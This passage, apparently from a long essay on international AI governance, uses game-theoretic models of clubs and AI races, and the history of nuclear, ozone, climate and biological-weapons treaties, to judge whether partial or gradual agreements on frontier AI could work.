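Reaching ten members is harder than keeping them. Suppose the penalty is the loss of access to members' markets, and each market is worth 1 to an outsider. A club of eight can then impose a penalty of 8, which is enough to make a ninth country join. A club of six can impose only 6, so a seventh country stays out and existing members leave until four remain. Barrett argues more generally in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when members use sanctions, every country prefers to take part if enough others do. A gradual approach can therefore work if the club starts above the threshold, but a club that starts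 just below it may never grow.

Penalties also have to be credible, and a threat to restrict trade may not be, because the restriction hurts the country that imposes it. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, threatened to restrict trade with non-members. Barrett thinks this threat was credible mainly because members feared leakage, the movement of production to non-members, which gave them their own reasons to block imports. Leakage weakens a partial treaty, but it can also give members a motive to enforce it. Barrett was less hopeful about using this method elsewhere, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

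### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for an AI club. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. One possible standard would require a licence to develop any model that uses more than a set amount of computation. Because national regulators would deal with the companies, the plan should reassure governments that do not want foreign inspectors near their leading laboratories.

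Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Aviation already has a somewhat similar system, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short of international safety standards. Trager and colleagues also borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Researchers have tried to measure the effects of its blacklists.

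The plan makes enforcement a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes effort, and each country would rather leave it to the others. But a country that stops enforcing the trade rules loses its own certificate, so states would have to organise to avoid enforcement.

Trager and colleagues concede that if a key state left, others might follow in a cascade. This can happen in the ten-country example because the club is least able to deter the member whose market it needs most. Suppose one large country's market is worth 4 to an outsider and each of the nine small countries' markets is worth 0.6. A small country that leaves the full club loses 8.8, which is more than 7, so it stays. The large country loses only 5.4, so it leaves. Each remaining member would then lose only 4.8 by leaving, and the club shrinks back to four.

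The United States and China are each like the large country in this example because they have huge home markets and their own developers. A certification club without either of them could still protect its members' markets and discipline smaller producers, but it would have little influence over the most dangerous work.

Another difficulty is exclusion. Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club include being able to shut out or penalise non-members at low cost. That is plausible for chips, but harder for software, as Trager and colleagues admit, and impossible for a model whose weights are already online. Their plan also does not cover military AI, where they expect control to be slower and harder to achieve.

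Half of the scheme, conditional market access, already exists in the EU. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares it to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the internal market. Trager and colleagues would accept a small founding group that expands later. The Institute for Law & AI notes that groups such as the G7 can often set policy faster because their members already partly agree.

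### High compliance and shallow promises

States keep most of the treaties they sign, and few treaties contain any punishment for breaking them. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that punishments are largely unnecessary. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagreed in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). In a passage that Barrett quotes, they argue that compliance is high because "states are avoiding deep cooperation" and promising very little, since they are unwilling or unable to enforce more demanding treaties.

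If the precaution in the example cost 2 instead of 10, every country would take it out of self-interest, since it gets 3 back. A treaty requiring the precaution would then have ten members and perfect compliance, but zero depth.

Barrett tested the dispute by assuming that the Chayeses are right and every member always keeps its word. The stable coalition in the example still has four members, because countries remain free not to join. Barrett adds that the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave like an outsider, so a penalty strong enough to stop countries from leaving will also stop them from cheating. For an AI agreement, then, who stays out matters more than how well the members comply.

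But the depth objection is decisive only against treaties with no depth at all, since a shallow treaty can still be better than a deep one. Suppose a country that takes a half-strength precaution gives every country 1.5 and bears a cost of only 3, because the easiest measures come first. If all ten countries take it, each gains 12 and together they gain 120, compared with 80 from the four-member treaty on the full precaution. The shallow treaty is also easier to sustain. A country that leaves saves 3 and loses 1.5, so a penalty of 1.5 is enough to keep everyone in, compared with 7 for the full precaution. Barrett likewise prefers a "broad but shallow" treaty to a "narrow but deep" one when the total cost of action falls as more countries take part.

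The political scientist Thomas Hale challenges the model. In *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), a paper on climate change, he argues that the main obstacle is often the lack of any reason to start, rather than free riding. Some countries do have a reason, because acting also benefits them at home, and their actions can lower the cost for countries that act later. Institutions should then help willing countries start and make it easy for others to follow, even if the early promises are voluntary and uneven.

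Suppose a precaution initially costs a country 10 and brings it a benefit of 3, and each country that adopts it lowers the cost for the others by 2. Once four have acted, the fifth pays 2 and gets 3, so it acts without a treaty, and the rest follow. If each adoption lowers the cost by only 1.5, the fifth country still faces a cost of 4, so it stays out and cooperation stops at four. A modest difference in how fast costs fall can thus determine whether cooperation spreads from a few countries to all of them.

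For AI, the answer probably depends on the precaution. Testing methods, auditing tools and secure hardware should get cheaper as more developers use them. But when one developer holds back a powerful model, racing can become more rewarding for the others. Hale's argument therefore supports shared safety tools much better than it supports a pause by a few developers.

### When one failure is enough

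All the examples so far assume that each precaution helps a little. Some critics of partial arrangements think AI is different because a single disaster anywhere would be enough to harm everyone, so rules that cover only most developers are useless.

Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the total risk is 5.9%. If an agreement halves the risk at two of them, the total falls to 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98), or 3.95%.

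| Situation | Yearly risk at each developer | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2%, 2%, 2% | 5.9% |
| Agreement covers two developers | 1%, 1%, 2% | 3.95% |
| Same agreement, some leakage | 1%, 1%, 3% | 4.9% |
| Same agreement, leakage doubles the third risk | 1%, 1%, 4% | 5.9% |
| Agreement covers all three | 1%, 1%, 1% | 3.0% |

Covering two of the three developers achieves about two-thirds of what covering all of them would, even though one failure anywhere is a disaster, so the fence is a bad comparison. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe falls from about 45% to 33%. That is a large improvement, but 33% is still terrible, and the critics are right that partial coverage is not enough on its own. However careful the two members become, the total annual risk cannot fall below the outsider's 2%.

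Leakage can cancel the gain. If risky work moves to the third developer and doubles its risk, the total risk returns to 5.9%. A smaller increase leaves some benefit.

The result also depends on who joins. Suppose two careful developers have a risk of 0.5% each and a reckless one has 5%. The total is again about 5.9%, but halving the risk at the two careful developers lowers it only to 5.5%. Voluntary arrangements may well attract careful developers and leave out the reckless ones, who account for most of the risk.

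### Models of an AI race

In the pollution models, restraint burdens whoever practices it and benefits everyone. In an AI race, restraint can also mean losing to a rival, and recent models differ mainly in the weight they give that loss relative to disaster.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rivals, each trying to maximise its own capability minus some multiple of the other's. Whoever slows down for safety loses ground, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the model leaves disaster out of the rivals' objectives, and the race follows almost directly from that assumption.

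*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model that again includes the risk of disaster. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to a top speed that exceeds the fixed pace of safety research. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. There is no danger while the best model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

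The outcome depends on a single summary of the risk, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. It has two critical values, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the pace of safety research as a fraction of top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β is the rate at which its profit falls with its rival's capability. In one of their examples, *g* is ½, α is 2 and β is 1, so the critical values are 0.5 and 1.

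- Below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research for good, because either would gain by racing, whatever the other did.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The middle range is the most interesting for gradualists. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither gains by pacing alone. With a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a committed racer earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, which is enough to keep the race going. An unenforced agreement could end the race by giving each firm grounds to expect that the other will slow down too. In the low range, such an agreement would be useless, and only an outside penalty like Nordhaus's could help.

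Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can develop a model internally for some time before anyone sees it can build a lead that its rival cannot erase. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if this delay is short, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track internal progress. The firms in their model care only about lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

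They have only two players, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which acknowledges that the real race may have more. Both models also take the pace of safety learning as given, although in reality developers choose how much to spend on it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead emphasizes the difference between a front-runner, which may pause from a position of strength, and a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners. It examines how severe a catastrophe would have to be for pausing to serve a state's own interest.

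*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of a pact between two blocs depends on how much defecting first improves a bloc's chance of winning. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long such a pact can last. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. But both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months. As the warning time shrinks, the two sides need more monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. If both sides also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, and halving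 the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

Gan also finds a form of leakage when one country restrains itself and the other keeps racing. If the leader adopts a monthly ceiling on risk, it lowers its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall risk of one, because the ceiling slows the leader late in the race and lets the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

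The month counts come from an invented scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so they are not forecasts. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, not the risk that inspectors will learn secrets. Including that risk would increase the burden of monitoring, and if the burden were twice what Gan assumes, the two countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start.

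## How earlier dangerous technologies came under international rules

States have learned only slowly what they gain and lose from international agreements. The rules on nuclear weapons, the precedent that writers on AI turn to most, took half a century to build. Governments first tried to create a comprehensive authority and settled for partial arrangements only after that failed.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

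In March 1946 a US government committee proposed that the United Nations create an Atomic Development Authority. The committee's expert advisers, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would not be enough, so the authority would own the world's uranium and carry out all work that could lead to a bomb, while states could pursue peaceful uses under its licence. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no state could seize all of them if the scheme collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that nobody proposed anything so intrusive for any other weapon in the 1940s.

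Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to negotiate for the United States, changed the plan before presenting it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His version returned mining and refining to private companies. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto in the Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones within three months. Because only the United States had any, it would have had to act first.

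Neither side made a real concession in the following six months, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet text did change, however, according to papers from Stalin's files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and in November Stalin let him add permanent inspection bodies. But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and 40 years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

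Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had more than one sufficient cause. Monitoring strict enough to reassure Washington would have let foreigners see more of the Soviet Union than Stalin thought safe. Many American officials saw no hurry, because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and would need many years to catch up. Both governments soon came to negotiate mainly for propaganda. Baruch also spent much of his effort on the veto, although critics told him at the time that it hardly mattered. If a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council did.

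The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear bombs in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The Soviet papers give little support to the view, which a gradualist might hold, that pursuing a comprehensive authority wasted those years. Stalin had already decided to build the bomb and would probably have refused any smaller agreement that stopped him.

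### Smaller steps, from 1957 to 1997

President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker body in December 1953. According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 nations unanimously approved its statute in October 1956, and the agency came into being in July 1957. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) notes that this was more than ten years after the first proposals for world control. The agency owned no mines and could not forbid anything. Its job was to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that states did not use its help for military purposes. Promotion carried risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that was outside the agency's inspection system. Still, the IAEA built up a staff of inspectors and a set of routines that later treaties could use.

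The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 grew out of public alarm. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing. Formal talks began in 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that year, but the pause collapsed in 1961. Disagreement over inspection blocked a full ban. Seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would accept very few visits to its territory. After the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which outsiders could detect, and continued to allow underground tests.

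Radioactive carbon in the air, which atmospheric nuclear tests had roughly doubled in the northern hemisphere, has been falling since the mid-1960s. The arms race hardly slowed after the partial test ban of 1963. About three-quarters of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests took place underground, and France and China, which did not join the treaty, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. States did not finish negotiating a full ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. The partial ban is probably the best nuclear evidence that a limited agreement can displace a fuller one, because it ended most of the fallout that people had been protesting against. The evidence is not conclusive, since states were already deadlocked over inspections for a full ban in 1963 and might have remained so.

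The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspection. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a vague promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American and Soviet security guarantees also gave many allies less reason to build their own weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

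The spread of nuclear weapons to new countries slowed much more than the growth of stockpiles did. The figures below are rounded, except the last, which comes from an annual monitoring report cited in L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026).

| Year | Step | Nuclear-armed states | Warheads in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | 1 | Fewer than 20 |
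| 1957 | IAEA founded | 3 | 6,000 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban | 4 | 33,000 |
| 1968 | NPT signed | 5, and probably Israel | 39,000 |
| 2026 | – | 9 | 12,187 |

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of the later fall came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and from cuts each made as the Cold War ended.

In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the NPT in good standing, had been working on a nuclear bomb. The IAEA had been checking the material and sites that Iraq declared. Some of the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones under inspection, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the reforms that followed. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that the agency could start some new measures, such as taking environmental samples and using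 satellite images, under powers it already had. It needed new legal authority for others, such as getting information about a country's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement that would provide this authority and that states could choose to sign. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with inspection agreements had such an agreement in force, leaving about a quarter without one (IAEA 2025).

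A partial arrangement can mislead, but it can also be improved. Iraq would have looked compliant on any count of its declared nuclear material. An AI developer could look compliant in the same way if it let evaluators test the models it announced but kept a stronger one for internal use. The agency already had inspectors, members and a board when it discovered that its checks missed undeclared material, and it produced a remedy in about six years, less time than it would have taken to build all of that from nothing.

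Nuclear rules have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, ended in February 2026, leaving those weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). In May, NPT members failed to agree on a final document at a third consecutive review conference. Iran was the sticking point, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). The IAEA (2026) had told Iran in January that it could not conclude, without declarations and access, that nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran replied that attacks on the country had made normal inspection legally untenable.

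### Ozone, where the rules tightened quickly

Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985, states signed the Vienna Convention, a framework that committed them to do research and share information but didn't limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica.

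The protocol came in September 1987, and its members then tightened it repeatedly:

- In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s.
- In 1990 they agreed to end it altogether by 2000, and set up a fund to help poorer countries.
- In 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996.
- In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

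Members of the Montreal Protocol have cut their production and use of the chemicals it controls by about 99%. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to persist until about the 2060s.

The Montreal Protocol's design helped it work. Members can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them without a new round of ratification. Scientific and technical panels regularly report to members on what is possible. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and the trade restrictions that Barrett discusses gave outsiders a reason to join. Circumstances also helped. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986, when it could see a market for substitutes.

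Compliance with the CFC ban could also be checked without trusting the countries involved. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again. Scientists discovered the cheating without inspecting any factories. AI governance lacks this advantage, at least for software.

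### Climate and biological weapons, where they did not

Climate negotiators copied the ozone method and got much less from it. The framework convention of 1992 again led to a protocol, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required rich countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012. It took effect only in 2005, the United States never ratified it, and China and India had no targets. After talks failed at Copenhagen in 2009, the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country set its own goal. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 22 billion tonnes in 1992 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

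Some of this may be progress compared with what would have happened otherwise. Before the Paris Agreement, the UN projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. By 2025, its projection under existing policies was 2.8°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for part of that fall, and climate policy helped make them cheap, which fits Hale's model of catalytic cooperation. Still, a framework convention followed by a protocol took countries from an agreement on ozone research to an agreed phase-out in five years. Climate negotiations have followed the same sequence for more than 30 years, and global carbon emissions have not yet fallen. The main reason is that a few companies could replace CFCs at modest cost, whereas fossil fuels powered almost the whole economy.

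The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, failed differently. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it had no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, but soon after signing it secretly began expanding its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

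Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets. More than 50 years after it was signed, the convention still has no inspectors and only a few permanent staff. The ban may have discouraged some governments from acquiring biological weapons, and none now openly defends them, but nobody can measure that effect. For chemical weapons, a 1925 agreement banned only their use, and a convention with inspectors did not follow until 1993. Its members had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of their declared stocks by 2023, although Syria, which joined in 2013, kept some of its weapons back and used them.

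Weak international rules have only sometimes become strong. The rules on ozone did so within a few years, those on nuclear inspection after a scandal, and those on chemical weapons after almost 70 years. The rules on biological weapons have not strengthened at all. The speed seems to have depended on whether members could detect cheating without intruding on each other, and whether they could give up the technology without losing much. Limits on frontier AI therefore look harder to achieve than limits on CFCs, at least until someone finds a way to verify them without intruding.

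### Whether rules can come before a disaster

Many gradualists want to build AI institutions before the most dangerous systems exist. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, calls this nearly impossible. The United States builds most frontier models and can regulate them at home, so it has little to gain from a treaty. Verification would expose secrets that both great powers are starting to guard. Middle powers have neither the leverage nor the expertise to push an agreement through. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is. Leicht cites the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and nearly failed once leaders noticed that AI mattered to their economies. They had no reason to honour compromises that junior officials had struck under different priorities. A treaty that took several years to negotiate could face several such changes.

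Leicht concludes that effective agreements will be narrow and will come after something has gone wrong. Leicht's model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. People had argued for years that a naval race was wasteful, without effect. In Leicht's account, the treaty became possible when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht therefore recommends that researchers keep short, modular proposals ready for a crisis meeting, written in the language of the officials who will need them.

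The naval treaty stopped the race in battleships, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies began competing in those. A second treaty, in 1930, covered cruisers too. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Leicht's other model, the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme, held for three years before the United States withdrew. Agreements that arise from a brief alignment of interests tend to end when those interests shift, as Leicht admits of the Iran deal.

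Chatham House, a British research institute, agrees that rapid progress may have to wait until the harm from inaction becomes too great. It cites the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, which led to new nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2008, which led to stronger capital requirements for banks. But it puts more emphasis on technical and institutional preparation before a crisis, because crises usually produce some kind of governance and its quality depends on that preparation.

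Chernobyl supports this point more strongly than Chatham House's short account suggests. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September states had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of an accident and one on helping each other after it. They could move so fast because they had a first draft in the voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which few governments had shown much interest in. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators likewise agreed on new capital rules in about two years by working through the Basel Committee, which had set bank standards since the 1970s. The committee's earlier rules had not prevented the crisis, and they may have given false comfort by letting large banks use their own models to estimate risk.

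In both cases a standing institution had the staff to write the draft and the members to adopt it. This counts against the stronger version of Leicht's advice, which would shift effort away from building institutions in advance, because supporters of a proposal would then have to find an organisation to take it up during an emergency.

Crises do not reliably produce international rules. Covid-19 killed millions of people and disrupted every economy. Governments began negotiating a pandemic agreement while the virus was still spreading, but they did not adopt a text until May 2025, three and a half years later. They left the hardest question, how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for a later annex.

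States have also made rules before any disaster. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries banned military bases and nuclear tests on the continent and gave each other the right to inspect any station. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind, before any army had used them widely. The Montreal Protocol is a partial example. The ozone hole over Antarctica had alarmed people by 1987, but scientists had not yet proved its cause, and most of the expected skin cancers were still decades away.

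These cases show that states sometimes act in advance. They are weaker evidence against Leicht, because states were mostly giving up things they did not yet have and did not much want, whereas frontier AI is already valuable to its owners. The better lesson may be to start by banning the parts of AI that nobody much wants, such as systems designed to copy themselves beyond their owners' control.

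The line between preventive and reactive agreements is also less clear than the dispute implies. Leicht counts the Iran deal as a reaction because everyone already knew what nuclear weapons could do, even though the deal was meant to prevent a bomb that did not exist. By that definition, the NPT was also a reaction, and an AI agreement signed now would be one too, since it would follow the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Governments have begun to respond to smaller alarms. Chesterman reports that cybersecurity worries led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, though the scheme is voluntary and its tests are secret.

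Any plan to act after the first disaster assumes that people will still be able to respond. They were able to after Hiroshima, Chernobyl and the bank failures, but the worst outcomes that people fear from AI would leave them unable to.

### What a few cases cannot show

These histories are much better evidence of how an outcome can come about than of how often it does. There are perhaps a dozen well-known cases, and writers pick them knowing how they ended. Scholars pick ozone to support framework agreements and climate to question them. The sample also leaves out technologies that states never tried to govern together. Averaging across many treaties helps with this problem, but most treaties cover much more routine subjects.

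The outcome of a single case may also have depended on chance. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early nuclear years as one observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and they think he would probably have handled atomic diplomacy differently from Truman. They therefore advise against treating the plan's failure as the main evidence. It is more useful to study how officials formed their beliefs, such as how they became so sure that the Soviet Union was far behind.

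Luck matters most in judging the largest claim about nuclear governance, that it helped prevent a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A different officer might have passed the warning to his superiors. Eighty years without a nuclear war are weak evidence that the institutions worked, just as a decade without an AI catastrophe would be. If the yearly chance of war had been 1%, the world would still have had a 45% chance of avoiding one for eighty years, compared with 92% at a yearly chance of 0.1%. People can also study this record only because no such war happened.

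### How far AI resembles the bomb

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works list large differences between the two technologies. AI is a general-purpose technology already used throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device. Private companies lead in AI, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Hiroshima made the power of the bomb clear, but experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. AI also changes faster than most institutions can.

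Zaidi and Dafoe add a difference that may matter more than any of these. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, more nuclear weapons bring it little, whereas nobody can see a point at which better AI would stop being useful. Hatz reports a related argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep others out. If so, an AI treaty may have to wait until the leading powers see a similar interest in restraint. The history fits this reasoning only loosely, because the superpowers went on adding tens of thousands of warheads after each could destroy the other. But this buildup did not stop them from cooperating over other countries' weapons.

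Some differences from the nuclear case make AI easier to govern. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and were in less direct conflict. According to Hatz's review, the researcher Mauricio Baker argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on the advanced chips that frontier AI needs and governments develop the methods in time. Others reply that chips give off no radiation to detect, and that a model's weights can spread once released, which has no close nuclear parallel. For the same reasons, most works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress that a direct copy would fit badly.

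Hatz still sees value in the comparison, because a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software teaches something, as does one that failed for reasons that still apply. Boudreaux and colleagues warn, based on the Baruch Plan, that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead, which is a problem for current American proposals to control chips. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, despite extreme secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore rejects plans in which a leading AI project leaves its safety work until just before it succeeds, because its rivals would be close behind and it would have very little time to do that work.

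## What treaty statistics and opinion surveys show

Comparing many treaties reduces the distortion that luck and selective memory can introduce into the history of a single one. The largest such comparison appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, who co-wrote the study, describes it as the first systematic review of what treaties achieve and gives its main finding in the title.

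### Fifty-three treaties compared

The team looked for every quantitative study of a treaty among more than two countries. One member told Nautilus magazine that they had searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, only about 82 of which gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour, migration and trade. To put them on one scale, the synthesis converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). A z-statistic mixes the size of an effect with how precisely a study measured it. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and another finds a cut of 20%, with a standard error of 15 points. The first result has a z-statistic of 4 and the second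 only 1.3, although the second treaty may have cut pollution ten times as much. The synthesis is therefore better at showing whether treaties had a detectable effect than how large it was.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record, since child labour and other human rights abuses increased among its members. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was one of the treaties that did most to reduce child labour.

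An average near zero can include successes, such as the Montreal Protocol in the environmental group. It is also unclear which group an AI agreement would belong to. A certificate that gives access to markets would resemble a trade treaty, while a ban on certain models would be closer to arms control.

The team compared four ways of holding members to account in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only treaties with enforcement did better than the rest. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in the other fields are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement. This is a problem for gradualists, because most existing AI arrangements rely on reporting and transparency.

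But the evidence does not establish that sanctions make treaties effective, because nobody has observed the same treaty with and without sanctions. States accept sanctions more readily when they already want a treaty to work, so enforcement may reflect that commitment rather than cause the treaty's success.

Other findings are more favorable to partial arrangements. Treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because a large forum has to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. The effects were also largest around the time of signing. According to Hoffman, studies that measured from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from entry into force found none. If negotiating and signing produce most of a treaty's effect, a declaration that never becomes binding might achieve nearly as much. But the effects might also appear around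 signing because governments sign when they have already decided to change.

### Whether treaties change states or attract willing ones

Comparisons of treaty members with non-members face a selection problem, because states choose which treaties to join and tend to choose those they already mean to keep. Suppose 100 countries can join a treaty on AI testing that has no effect. Fifty of them already plan to test their systems carefully, and the other 50 do not. If 40 of the careful countries and 10 of the careless ones join, 80% of members will test carefully, compared with 20% of non-members. A researcher who only compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty had made testing much more common.

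Selection effects usually make a treaty look more effective than it is, but they can make it look less effective if the worst offenders sign for show. Researchers also have few non-members to compare with members of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, because nearly every state joined within about five years. The evidence that the convention harms children is therefore weak.

Researchers have several partial remedies. They can compare members with non-members of similar wealth and political system, or compare each country with itself before and after it joined, which removes the influence of its permanent features. They can also adjust for global trends. None of these methods accounts for a new government that signs the treaty and carries out reforms it had planned anyway. An ideal study would find something that pushed countries into a treaty at random. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016),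 in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, think this is very unlikely to exist, because largely the same people decide whether to join and whether to comply.

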